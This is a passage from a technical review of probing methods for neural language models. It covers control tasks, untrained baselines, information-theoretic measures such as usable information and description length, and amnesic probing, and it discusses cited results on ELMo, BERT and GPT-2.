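The main reply came from Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. They agree that probing needs baselines but object to using the control task as one. In real English, *love* can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag. The ideal solution to the control task is therefore a lookup table that returns the tag seen in training and guesses the most frequent tag for new words, so choosing probes for high selectivity means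 choosing probes that are bad at memorizing. They question this preference because knowing a language involves memorizing many words.

The two sides interpret the same errors differently. Hewitt and Liang noticed that their larger probe often tagged the second word of names like "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun. They suspected that the probe was combining two separate cues, the final *-s* and the fact that the word is part of a name, to draw a distinction that ELMo itself does not make. Pimentel and colleagues answer that the larger probe is more accurate overall, so the more selective probe must mislead more often.

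I find neither reading decisive, because the control task measures one particular skill, and a probe can learn a real task without that skill. If a word's vector identifies the preceding word, for example, a probe could learn from its labels that nouns often follow *the*. This rule doesn't help on the control task, so it raises the probe's selectivity even though the probe learned it from the labels.

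Hewitt and Liang's results include a case of high selectivity without learned context. They passed ELMo's context-free word vectors through an untrained network, which mixes information between words at random. A linear probe on the output reached 96.3% accuracy on part-of-speech tagging, with a selectivity of 20.6. So Barez and colleagues go too far when they write that high selectivity indicates that a representation "genuinely encodes the target property". High selectivity rules out one simple explanation of the probe's score but leaves others open.

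Low selectivity is also ambiguous evidence that a probe has learned the task itself. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) compared ordinary probes on GPT-2 with a method that trains a short prefix of vectors to make GPT-2 output the label itself. The prefix method had the lowest selectivity, at 19.8 points, against 24.4 for a probe with hidden layers and 40.8 for a linear one. Yet it learned the least by itself in a test on GPT-2 with random weights, where its tagging accuracy was 13%, about the same as always guessing the most common tag, while the probe with hidden layers still reached 48%.

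To explain the contradiction, they also ran the control task on the random network. Control-task accuracy fell from 70% to 46% for the probe with hidden layers and from 74% to 8% for the prefix method. This accuracy therefore depends on the representation as well as the probe, so low selectivity may simply mean that the network makes words easy to identify.

Control tasks are also hard to extend beyond single words, as Belinkov points out, because a whole sentence rarely occurs twice. Researchers have to find some other feature that a probe might exploit. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses position. Its probes predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will lead to a correct answer when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting how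 early a state comes. One of the controls therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis scored higher than this control, by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Random labels with no such structure make a much weaker test. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) reports that a probe with an attention mechanism predicted DeepSeek-R1's final answers with 88% accuracy, against 32% for a linear probe, and that the same probe did no better than chance after training on random labels. But no probe, however large, can learn to predict the answers from labels unrelated to them, so the result doesn't show how much of the 88% accuracy came from the probe learning the task rather than reading the representation.

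### Untrained networks and static vectors

Another approach keeps the real labels but replaces the trained network with an untrained one. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) probed trained LSTMs, an older type of network that processes a sentence word by word, and compared them with an LSTM with random, untrained weights. They also compared them with a lookup table that gives each word its most frequent tag. The probes predicted parts of speech and supertags, which are more than 1,300 categories that describe how a word combines with its neighbors.

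| Task and amount of probe training data | Lookup table | Untrained LSTM | Best language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, all | 89.9 | 93.7 | 97.0 |
| Supertags, all | 71.6 | 85.4 | 93.1 |
| Part of speech, 1% | 81.8 | 74.5 | 94.8 |
| Supertags, 1% | 62.3 | 60.9 | 83.9 |

With all the data, the untrained network gets more than half of the language model's advantage over the lookup table. It has learned nothing about English, so its success must come from the words that pass through its random layers and from what the probe learns about them. If a probe scores 93.7 on random weights and 94 on a trained network, only the 0.3-point difference is evidence that the network learned anything in training.

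Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probe was recognizing neighboring words and memorizing which combinations went with which tags. When they trained probes to name a nearby word from a hidden state, probes on the untrained LSTM beat those on every trained one. Memorizing combinations also takes many examples, which fits the last two rows of the table. With 1% of the data, the untrained network drops below the lookup table, while the language model loses only about two points on part of speech. Limiting the probe's training data is a simple way to distinguish reading the representation from learning the task.

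However, similar probe accuracy on trained and untrained networks doesn't prove that training achieved nothing. Hewitt and Liang's probe with a hidden layer tagged parts of speech with 97.0% accuracy from ELMo's second layer and 97.1% from the untrained network. Selectivity was 8.8 for ELMo and 1.6 for the untrained network, which suggests that the probe relied less on word identity when it used ELMo's vectors.

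Transformers with random weights can also produce misleading results. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and the standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond. Similarly, the paper shows that a simple probe on a randomly initialized BERT predicts the sentiment of film reviews better than chance. It recommends also running every analysis on a randomized copy of the network, though it calls this a low bar. More specific comparisons, such as randomizing one block or using a partly trained network, can help show where a result comes from. Some studies, such as *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026), also train the random network's word embeddings so that it has as many trainable weights as the network under study.

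A comparison with static word vectors instead measures how much the sentence adds to the word. Pimentel and colleagues compared multilingual BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector, in eleven languages. They trained 50 probes for each comparison and kept the best. In English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech is 3.61 bits. With fastText, 0.39 bits remained, and with BERT, 0.23, a gain of 0.16 bits or 4.4% of the total. BERT did better than fastText on part of speech in only five of the eleven languages. On dependency labels it did better in all eleven, by 1.2% (Turkish) to 12.2% (English).

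These percentages make BERT look worse than it is, because fastText had already removed most of the uncertainty. BERT removed about 40% of what remained for English parts of speech and 55% for English dependency labels. The slightly negative results in six languages reflect the limits of the probes and the data, since one can in principle recover the word from BERT's vectors, which therefore contain at least as much information as the word alone. Still, Pimentel and colleagues have good grounds for concluding that part-of-speech tagging is a poor test of what a network encodes about context.

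They proposed this comparison to replace control tasks, but the choice between the two may make little difference. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, showed that the two criteria have very similar errors when both are computed from the probe's loss instead of its accuracy. Other researchers prefer to measure how compactly a probe can describe the labels.

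### When the wording gives the answer away

A probe may also succeed by using a cue that merely correlates with the property. In ordinary sentences, meaning is a strong clue to syntax, as in the example of the chef and the onion.

Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, removed word meaning as a clue. They trained two syntactic probes on normal English sentences and tested them on sentences in the style of Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky". They made these by replacing nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with invented words of the same grammatical form, so each sentence kept its parse tree. A probe that had isolated syntax should have done as well on these sentences as on normal ones.

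Both probes did worse on all three models, which were BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa (a variant of BERT). The probe that learns to reconstruct the whole parse tree found 15.4 percentage points fewer of the correct links on average. The other, Hewitt and Manning's structural probe, was scored by how well its predicted distances between words correlate with the true ones. On that measure, BERT's lead over a baseline that ignores the words and predicts a typical tree for a sentence of that length fell from 0.078 to 0.037, or by 53%. RoBERTa's lead fell by 77%, and GPT-2 did worse than a baseline that links each word to the next.

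The experiment shows that a score on ordinary sentences mixes syntax with meaning, but the drop does not measure how much syntax the models lack. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell acknowledge that the fault may lie with the probes, which were trained on normal sentences, where meaning is a useful shortcut. A fair test would also train the probes on nonsense sentences, but there were too few invented words for that. The invented words were also presumably absent from the models' training data. On the tree-reconstruction measure, BERT still beat the best baseline by 20.4 points, so some information useful for parsing remains when the meaning is removed.

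Researchers often probe newer models for more abstract properties, but the wording of a prompt can reveal these too. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) sorts prompts into six levels of cognitive difficulty. Its probes reach 90% accuracy, where chance is 16.7%. A classifier that uses only word counts, with no language model, reaches 73%. The representation can therefore account for at most the remaining 17 points, and a better text classifier might narrow that gap.

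Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, applied this kind of check to four well-known studies. For each, Garg trained classifiers on a simple description of the input to get a "floor", and then calculated how much of the remaining room the published probe had covered:

share recovered = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

In one study, probes read a user's age, gender, education and social status from Llama-2-Chat with 94% to 98% accuracy, but a classifier trained on the text of the conversations got 92% to 98%. The conversations were role-plays written to reveal these attributes, so the results can't show whether the model represents them. The evidence is stronger for probes that classify statements as true or false. When the statements compare two numbers, a text classifier gets 97% to 99%, and the probe adds little. But probes trained on those comparisons also judged Spanish–English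 translations with 97% accuracy, while the text classifier got 49%. If the ceiling is perfect accuracy, the probe closes (0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) = 0.94 of the gap between the text classifier and that ceiling. Cues about the wording of numbers don't carry over to translations, so the probe must have found something more general.

A researcher can also choose test examples whose wording suggests the wrong answer, as Papadimitriou and colleagues did with unlikely subjects and objects. *Structured but Silent* (2026) uses 220 deceptively worded requests to test probes that predict what kind of capability a request calls for. On these requests, the probes on Llama 3.1 8B beat a classifier based on word counts by 12 to 23 percentage points, depending on the category.

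### When every probe succeeds

A probe can pass all these checks and still be of limited use because its accuracy can't rise any further. In *Calibrated concept profiles*, Wilam (2026) trained linear probes for 164 elements of the Python programming language on OpenCoder-1.5B, a small model for writing code. Each probe had to distinguish an element in its proper role, such as the *for* that opens a loop, from the same text elsewhere, such as the word *for* in a comment, so the word alone was not enough to tell them apart. Wilam tested one untrained version of the model and three checkpoints saved during training.

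On the untrained network's residual stream (the token vectors passed from layer to layer), median accuracy was 0.653, and none of the 164 elements reached 0.99. The median was 0.998 at the first trained checkpoint, after 4.19 billion tokens of text, and 0.999 at the other two, the last after about 2 trillion tokens. At each trained checkpoint, between 145 and 148 elements scored 0.99 or above.

The rise in probe accuracy from 0.653 to 0.998 is good evidence that training made the distinctions accessible. For eight kinds of statement, the surrounding code also differed more than Wilam had intended, which may have helped the probes, but that can't explain so large a rise across the other elements. Accuracy was already at its ceiling after 0.2% of the training, so it couldn't rank the elements by how well the model represents them or show what the remaining 99.8% changed. A harder task, telling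 a *for* loop from a *for* inside a list expression, had the same problem because accuracy rose from about 0.7 on the untrained network to 0.999 at the first checkpoint.

The probe's margin, the distance of a test example from the boundary between the classes, still changed. Its median was 3.2 on the untrained network and 13.8, 16.5 and 14.8 at the three checkpoints. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) also looks for a measure to use alongside accuracy when tracking a model through pretraining, and one of its tests requires probes to beat a word-count baseline by at least 10 points. The 2019 part-of-speech results on ELMo had the same problem, with probes of very different capacities to memorize all scoring about 97%.

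## Does a probe measure information or ease of access?

Control tasks and untrained networks are useful checks only if reading a property from a representation differs from learning the task. Pimentel and colleagues argue that there is no difference. They use the mathematical definition of information to conclude that BERT's vectors contain exactly as much information about a sentence's syntax as the plain text does. In much of the later work on scoring probes, researchers try to identify what BERT adds if it doesn't add information.

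### Mutual information

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. For a label T, such as a word's part of speech, the uncertainty (or entropy) is

H(T) = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t)

summed over the possible labels t. Sixteen equally common tags would give 4 bits. Pimentel and colleagues' figure for English, 3.61 bits, is lower because its 16 tags are not equally common.

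Mutual information is the amount by which this uncertainty falls when one sees something else, in this case the representation R:

I(T;R) = H(T) − H(T|R)

H(T|R) is the average uncertainty about the label T that remains once the representation R is known. It is zero if R determines T, and it equals H(T) if R contains no information about T.

Nobody can calculate H(T|R) directly, because that requires the true probability of every label given every vector. A probe provides an estimate. Its loss on held-out text is the average of −log₂ of the probability it gave to the right label. This loss equals the true remaining uncertainty plus a penalty for errors in the probe's probabilities. The penalty is never negative, so

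I(T;R) ≥ H(T) − loss of the probe

The 0.23 bits that remained with BERT therefore mean that the mutual information is at least 3.61 − 0.23 = 3.38 bits. A better probe has a smaller penalty, so its estimate is closer to the true value. Pimentel and colleagues therefore recommend the best-performing probe available, however complex it is. On this view, a probe that has "learned the task" simply has a small penalty.

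### Why processing adds no information

The second half of the argument uses a standard theorem, the data-processing inequality. For a sentence S and any function f,

I(T;f(S)) ≤ I(T;S)

Anyone who has a sentence S can compute a function of it, f(S), so they can make every prediction that f(S) allows. BERT is such a function because it always gives the same vectors for the same sentence, so it can't add information about any label to what the sentence already contains.

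Now suppose that no two sentences ever get the same vectors. Then some function BERT⁻¹ turns the vectors back into the sentence, and the inequality applies a second time:

I(T;S) ≥ I(T;BERT(S)) ≥ I(T;BERT⁻¹(BERT(S))) = I(T;S)

The chain starts and ends with the same quantity, so everything in it is equal. BERT neither adds nor loses anything.

Pimentel and colleagues only assumed that the vectors are unique, because an exact coincidence in a continuous space is infinitely unlikely. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) later proved this for left-to-right transformers such as GPT-2 and Llama. With probability one over the random starting weights, different prompts give different vectors at the last token, and training doesn't change this. They also found no identical vectors in a comparison of about 5 billion pairs of prompts. Given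 GPT-2's vectors at every position of one layer, their algorithm recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each without a mistake.

If every layer preserves the sentence, every layer has the same information about syntax, so there is no point in asking where in the network BERT solves a task. Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing artificial neural networks*, point out that neuroscientists call this problem "decoding from the retina". A powerful enough decoder could identify objects from retinal activity, but that doesn't mean the retina recognizes objects. An untrained network has the same information too, because the proof by Nikolaou and colleagues also covers networks with random weights. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, add that if every sentence had its own number, that number would have the same mutual information with any property as BERT's representation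 of the sentence.

The same problem arises with factual knowledge. By this definition, the sentence "Ulaanbaatar is the capital of Mongolia" contains complete information about whether it is true, because the ideal probe can have all of geography built in.

Under Pimentel and colleagues' definition, BERT encodes syntax and so does the raw text, so no experiment is needed to show it. They therefore call the search for syntax in BERT "nonsensical", and say that a perfect probe would only measure a fact about language, which is how much information the rest of a sentence adds to the word. But they accept that BERT may make syntax easier to extract, and they asked other researchers to define "easier" rigorously.

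The theorem does limit what a probe can extract in some cases. In a left-to-right model, a token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it. GPT-2's vector for *onion* in "The onion chopped the chef" therefore depends only on "The onion", and no probe can get more information about the onion's role from it than those two words contain. Apart from such cases, we learn very little about a representation from mutual information.

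### Two bits and a linear probe

A small example shows what the definition leaves out. The representation consists of two numbers, a and b, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The label is their exclusive-or (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1 and 0 otherwise.

| a | b | Label | h₁ = max(0, a + b) | h₂ = max(0, a + b − 1) | h₁ − 2h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
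| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The label has one bit of entropy, and a and b together settle it, so the mutual information is one bit, the maximum.

A linear probe computes the score w₁a + w₂b + c and predicts 1 if the score is positive. Getting the two cases with label 0 right requires c < 0 and w₁ + w₂ + c < 0, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2c < 0. Getting the two cases with label 1 right requires w₁ + c > 0 and w₂ + c > 0, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2c > 0, so no weights can satisfy all four conditions.

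A line drawn by hand can get three of the four cases right, but a trained probe does worse. The error on the fourth case adds more to the loss than the three correct cases take away. The loss is lowest when all the weights are zero, which makes the probe give each label a probability of one half in every case. The probe therefore performs at chance, even though the representation contains all the information needed to determine the label.

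But a probe with two hidden units can compute the label. The last three columns of the table show one solution, in which the units compute h₁ and h₂ and the output h₁ − 2h₂ equals the label in every case.

Now suppose the network also computes the XOR of a and b and stores it as a third number. The mutual information is still one bit, but a linear probe can now predict the XOR perfectly. The network has done something useful by making the XOR easier to extract, but mutual information doesn't measure that change.

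### Usable information

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) redefines information so that it depends on what the observer can compute. The paper's example is an intercepted message in code. Like the raw file of Alain and Bengio's lion photograph, the message contains all the information but is of no use until someone decodes it.

Their definition adds a family V, the set of predictors that the observer is able to use. The remaining uncertainty about a label Y is then the lowest average loss within that family:

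H_V(Y|X) = inf E[−log₂ f[x](y)], over all f in V

The term f[x](y) is the probability that predictor f gives to label y after seeing x, and "inf" stands for the lowest value that members of the family can reach or approach. Usable information is the improvement over having no input (∅):

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X)

The family V must include predictors that ignore their input, which guarantees that usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information.

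For the XOR representation, the usable information is 1 − 1 = 0 bits if V is the set of linear probes, and 1 − 0 = 1 bit if V also includes probes with two hidden units. When the network adds the third number, the information usable by linear probes rises from 0 bits to 1. Processing can therefore create usable information, although it cannot increase mutual information, by the data-processing inequality.

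Probing experiments already fit this framework. As Hewitt and colleagues explain, choosing a type of probe fixes the family V, training searches V for the best probe, and the test loss estimates H_V(Y|X). The answer to "how much does BERT encode?" therefore depends on V. The theory doesn't specify which family to use, so a result is only meaningful together with the family used to obtain it. Researchers still use the idea to compare representations, for example in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026). *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) develops a related measure of how much a computationally limited observer can learn from a dataset.

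### Measuring what a layer adds to the word

Hewitt and Liang suspected that probes predict part of speech better from ELMo's first layer than from its second because words are easier to identify from the first layer. Hewitt and colleagues tested this explanation by measuring usable information.

Subtracting the score of a baseline B, such as the context-free word vector, from a layer's score can be misleading. Suppose a layer encodes part of speech only for ambiguous words like *love*. Most words aren't ambiguous, so the layer would score below the baseline even though it encodes exactly the information the baseline lacks.

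Conditional probing gives the baseline to both probes. One receives B joined to the layer's vector φ, and the other receives B joined to zeros:

conditional score = Perf([B; φ]) − Perf([B; 0])

If Perf is the negative of the loss, this estimates H_V(Y|B) − H_V(Y|B, φ), the usable information that the layer adds to the baseline. With linear probes on ELMo, the results in bits were:

| Property | Subtraction, layer 1 | Subtraction, layer 2 | Conditional, layer 1 | Conditional, layer 2 |
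|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 17 tags | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Part of speech, detailed tags | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Dependency labels | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Entities | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

The first layer's lead shrinks from 0.04 to 0.02 bits for the 17 tags, and from 0.04 to 0.01 bits for the detailed tags. Hewitt and Liang's suspicion was therefore mostly right. But the first layer still leads, whereas it trailed when they ranked the layers by selectivity.

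The effect was more striking in RoBERTa, which has twelve layers above its word vectors. Measured by subtraction, information about part of speech fades in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that only the information already available from the word fades, while the information from context lasts much deeper into the network. Conditional probing also made the layers look more alike for dependency labels, but it changed nothing for entities and sentiment. An early peak for part of speech, like the one in the BERT pipeline, may therefore partly reflect how long a network retains the identity of the input word.

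The conditional score can also credit a layer with information about the label that the layer doesn't carry by itself. Suppose the baseline stores a, the layer stores b, and the label is a XOR b. Neither a nor b predicts the label alone, so subtracting the baseline's score from the layer's gives 0. A conditional probe with a hidden layer would credit the layer with a full bit.

### Description length

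Two probes can reach the same accuracy with very different amounts of effort. Usable information doesn't capture this difference because it depends only on the best predictor in the family, not on how hard that predictor is to find. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed measuring the effort as well.

The description length is the fewest bits Alice would need to send Bob a set of labels when both have the representations but only Alice has the labels. If both also had the same trained probe, a label to which it gives probability p would take −log₂ p bits, so a good probe would let Alice send the labels in very few bits. But Bob doesn't have the probe, so Alice has to send it too, and the description length includes those bits. Memorizing takes many bits because everything the probe has memorized is in the weights that Alice has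 to send.

In a method called online coding, Alice never sends the weights. She sends the first few labels without a probe, at log₂ K bits each for K possible labels. She and Bob then train identical probes on those labels, and she uses the probe to encode the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue. If t₁ is the size of the first block and pᵢ is the probe trained on the first i blocks, the total is

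L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1)

Suppose Alice wants to send the grammatical roles of eight nouns, each a subject or an object, in blocks of two, two and four. Without a probe, this would take 8 bits. For each of two invented representations, the table shows the probability that the probe gives to each correct label and the resulting number of bits.

| Block | Labels Bob already has | Representation A | Representation B |
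|---|---|---|---|
| First 2 nouns | 0 | 0.50, cost 2 × 1 = 2 | 0.50, cost 2 × 1 = 2 |
| Next 2 nouns | 2 | 0.84, cost 2 × 0.25 = 0.5 | 0.50, cost 2 × 1 = 2 |
| Last 4 nouns | 4 | 0.93, cost 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 | 0.71, cost 4 × 0.5 = 2 |
| Total | | 2.9 | 6 |

With more training data, probes on A and B might become equally accurate, but A would still have the shorter code because its probe learned the pattern after two examples.

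Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiment on ELMo with a large probe that has two hidden layers of 1,000 units. The code lengths are in thousands of bits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real task | Accuracy, control task | Code length, real task | Code length, control task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (word vectors) | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

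On the word vectors, the probe is more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but the random tags take 1.7 times as many bits to encode. Voita and Titov tried ten probe sizes on this layer. Accuracy was higher on the random tags for eight of them, but the random tags never had the shorter code length. Whether accuracy was higher on layer 1 or layer 2 changed with the random starting point, while their code lengths stayed clearly different. A second version of the method, which unlike the first counts the bits needed to encode the probe's weights and removes unneeded units, gave similar code lengths. On layer 1, it cut the second and third stages of the probe from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for the real tags, but only to 272 and 260 for the random ones.

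Voita and Titov also claim that description length separates trained networks from untrained ones far better than accuracy does, but their figures support this less well. In their part-of-speech test on the edge-probing data, the code length was 462 thousand bits with a probe on ELMo's word vectors, 294 thousand with one on the first layer of an untrained ELMo, and 192 thousand with one on the first layer of the trained ELMo. The untrained network therefore achieved 168/270, or 62%, of the trained network's reduction in code length. Accuracy was 91.3%, 95.7% and 97.8% respectively, so the untrained network achieved 4.4/6.5, or 68%, of the gain in accuracy. The two shares are also close for constituents (12% and 16%) and dependencies (68% and 72%). They got a wider gap by dividing the code length without a probe by each probe's code length, a ratio that grows quickly as codes get short.

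Another weakness of description length is that it depends on the size of the dataset. In *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) therefore fix a target loss and measure how much data, or how many surplus bits, a probe needs to reach it.

Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, revised the argument that started the debate. They concede that mutual information describes a probe with unlimited data, which would have no use for pretrained representations. They instead measure how much the representation improves a probe's predictions after N training examples. This improvement starts at zero and, as N grows without limit, approaches mutual information, or usable information if the probe is too limited to reach that. The faster the improvement rises, the easier the information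 is to extract.

The measured information can even be negative. With very few examples of English dependency labels, probes on BERT did worse than predicting each label at its usual frequency, because they overfitted BERT's long vectors. Probes on fastText's context-free vectors still beat that baseline. With plenty of English data, a probe predicted part of speech nearly as well from random word vectors as from fastText, since either kind of vector identifies the word.

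### Accuracy against complexity

All of these measures combine a probe's performance with its complexity or its need for data into one number. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) report performance and complexity separately. They train many probes on the same representation, plot accuracy against complexity, and keep those for which no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. These probes form a curve called the Pareto frontier, and a representation is better if its curve is higher.

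They argue that neither end of the curve is informative by itself. By the argument above, the most accurate probe measures the information in the sentence. The simplest probes can do little except identify the word, so they work best on a one-hot vector, which only labels the word. Their higher accuracy on that vector doesn't show that it encodes more syntax than BERT's representations do.

They tried several definitions of complexity, including the size of a linear probe's weight matrix and how well a probe can memorize randomly shuffled labels. Under the weight-matrix definition, fastText and one-hot vectors beat multilingual BERT at every level of complexity when predicting part of speech in Basque, Finnish and Turkish. This result reflects poorly on either BERT or the task.

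Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues argued that part-of-speech tagging was too easy a test, since a lookup table already gets 72% to 87% of the tags right. They switched to parsing and measured probe complexity by memorization. The area under BERT's curve was 0.57 in English, compared with 0.40 for fastText, and BERT was also ahead in Basque, Finnish and Turkish. FastText stayed slightly ahead only in Marathi, at 0.27 against 0.25. A year later, Pimentel and Cotterell partly withdrew this objection, because the task is hard enough when the probe has few examples.

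The curve avoids having to choose one probe, but it still requires a definition of complexity, which they acknowledge is an open problem. Measuring complexity by the size of the weights can give different results from measuring it by memorization.

### Simple or powerful probes?

The best argument for powerful probes is that a weak one can miss information that a representation encodes. The XOR example shows that a linear probe can fail completely, and pretraining doesn't require a network to encode information in a form that a linear probe can extract. Ivanova and colleagues add that a linear probe is a poor model of the network's own nonlinear layers. Pimentel and Cotterell call the restriction to linear probes arbitrary.

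Defenders of simple probes can reply that a powerful probe succeeds too easily to be informative. If a linear probe can find grammatical role in a network that nobody trained to separate subjects from objects, the network arranges its vectors in a surprising way. Ivanova and colleagues treat the form of the probe as the hypothesis, and consider success more interesting when that form is simpler. Linear probes also seem to miss less in practice than the XOR example suggests. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), researchers had found nonlinear representations in small networks, but no case in which a pretrained large language model computes with a variable that it represents nonlinearly.

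Work on causal abstraction, a different method, also favors some limit on the probe. Causal abstraction tests whether a network follows a given algorithm by swapping parts of its activations and checking that the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Researchers first need a map from the activations to the algorithm's variables, and they usually make it linear. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, unrestricted maps can match any network to any algorithm. It also reports a perfect match on language models with random weights. Pimentel, a co-author, had recommended the most powerful probe five years earlier. The paper also found that the map needed for a perfect match became simpler as training went on, so the map's complexity still reflected what the network had learned after the accuracy of the match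 no longer could.

The dispute sometimes matters little in practice. Belinkov mentions a few studies in which complex probes scored higher than simple ones but ranked the representations in the same order. When the choice of probe does matter, the two sides are mostly answering different questions. To find out whether a property is present, a researcher should use the strongest probe available, although the answer is known in advance for any property that the sentence itself determines. Whether the property is accessible depends on the type of probe and the amount of training data, so the researcher has to state both.

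A small nonlinear probe approximates the network's next layer better than either a linear probe or a very large one. A transformer layer can compute an XOR with its hidden units, so a linear probe would underestimate what the layer can extract. A very large probe trained on a million labels could overestimate it, because such a probe can do things that a single layer can't. Even if the small probe succeeds, that shows only that the next layer could extract the property, not that it does.

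## Does the model use what a probe finds?

A network's activations can contain information that has no effect on its output. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks on tasks where a chosen property was useless, then probed for that property.

The networks classified pairs of sentences by whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Tense can matter here, since "she lives in Rome" doesn't follow from "she lived in Rome". MultiNLI, a standard dataset for this task, has 392,702 training pairs, and the researchers kept only the 69,652 whose main verbs were both in the past tense. Tense never varies in this subset, so it can't help distinguish the three answers. The researchers also built two similar subsets, one with only singular subjects and one with only singular objects. For comparison, they trained the same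 networks on equally large samples of the full dataset.

They then trained probes to read each property from the networks' sentence vectors. For one of the networks, an LSTM that averages its activations over the sentence, the probes had these accuracies, where chance is 50%:

| Property | Property varied in training | Property constant in training |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Subject number | 79.5 | 78.8 |
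| Object number | 76.1 | 75.5 |

The probes did almost equally well in both cases. They couldn't have done this by memorizing which verbs or nouns went with which label, because their training and test sets used different ones.

Most of the information came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with. With random vectors instead, accuracy on tense fell from about 82% to about 61%. This was still above chance, and accuracy was still similar whether tense had varied in training (63.8%) or not (63.1%).

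An artificial task gave a similar result. Networks had to decide whether two strings of *a*s and *b*s began with the same letter, and the researchers inserted a *c* into a random half of the strings. Probes detected the *c* well above chance. The probes were less accurate on smaller networks, which performed the task equally well, so networks may retain irrelevant details partly because they have spare capacity.

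None of this shows that BERT ignores tense. The word vectors presumably encoded tense because it helps predict which words occur together, and tense became useless only when training on sentence pairs began. Almost any property of a text might help BERT predict a missing word. To find out which properties it uses, researchers have to change its representations and see how this affects its output.

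### Removing a property

*Null It Out* (2020) introduced a method for deleting a property from a set of vectors, called iterative nullspace projection. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used it to test which properties BERT's word predictions depend on. For a property with two values, such as subject and object, the procedure is:

1. Train a linear probe for the property. Its weights define a direction w, scaled here to length one.
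2. Subtract from every vector the part that lies along this direction: h′ = h − (w·h)w. Now w·h′ = 0 for every word, so the probe gives the same answer for all of them.
3. Train a new probe on the changed vectors and remove its direction too. Continue until a new probe does no better than always guessing the most common label.
4. Pass the changed vectors on to the rest of the network and measure how much its predictions suffer.

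One round of removal is rarely enough. Suppose a representation consists of two numbers, which average (2, 1) for subjects and (−2, −1) for objects. The second number is so noisy that the probe's predictions depend almost entirely on the first. Removing the first number leaves averages of (0, 1) and (0, −1), so a second probe can still do better than chance.

Any large change to the vectors could harm the predictions, whatever information it removes. Elazar and colleagues therefore also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. They applied both kinds of removal to the last layer of BERT-base, which has 768 dimensions. Before any removal, BERT predicted 94% of the words correctly, largely because the words were in its input. All figures except the number of directions are percentages.

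| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions removed | Words correct, property removed | Words correct, random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, detailed | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Entities | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
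| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Elazar and colleagues report almost no correlation between probe accuracy and a property's importance to the model (a rank correlation of about 0.09, p = 0.87). This is weaker evidence than it looks, because their measure of importance includes damage that removing random directions would also cause. Removing dependency labels lowered performance by 87 points, but removing 738 random directions lowered it by 82, so at most about 5 points are due to the labels themselves. If importance is measured as the damage beyond that of random removal, the rank correlation calculated from their table is 0.58. Neither correlation is statistically significant, since with six properties it would have to reach about 0.89, and six are too few to show how well probe accuracy predicts importance in general.

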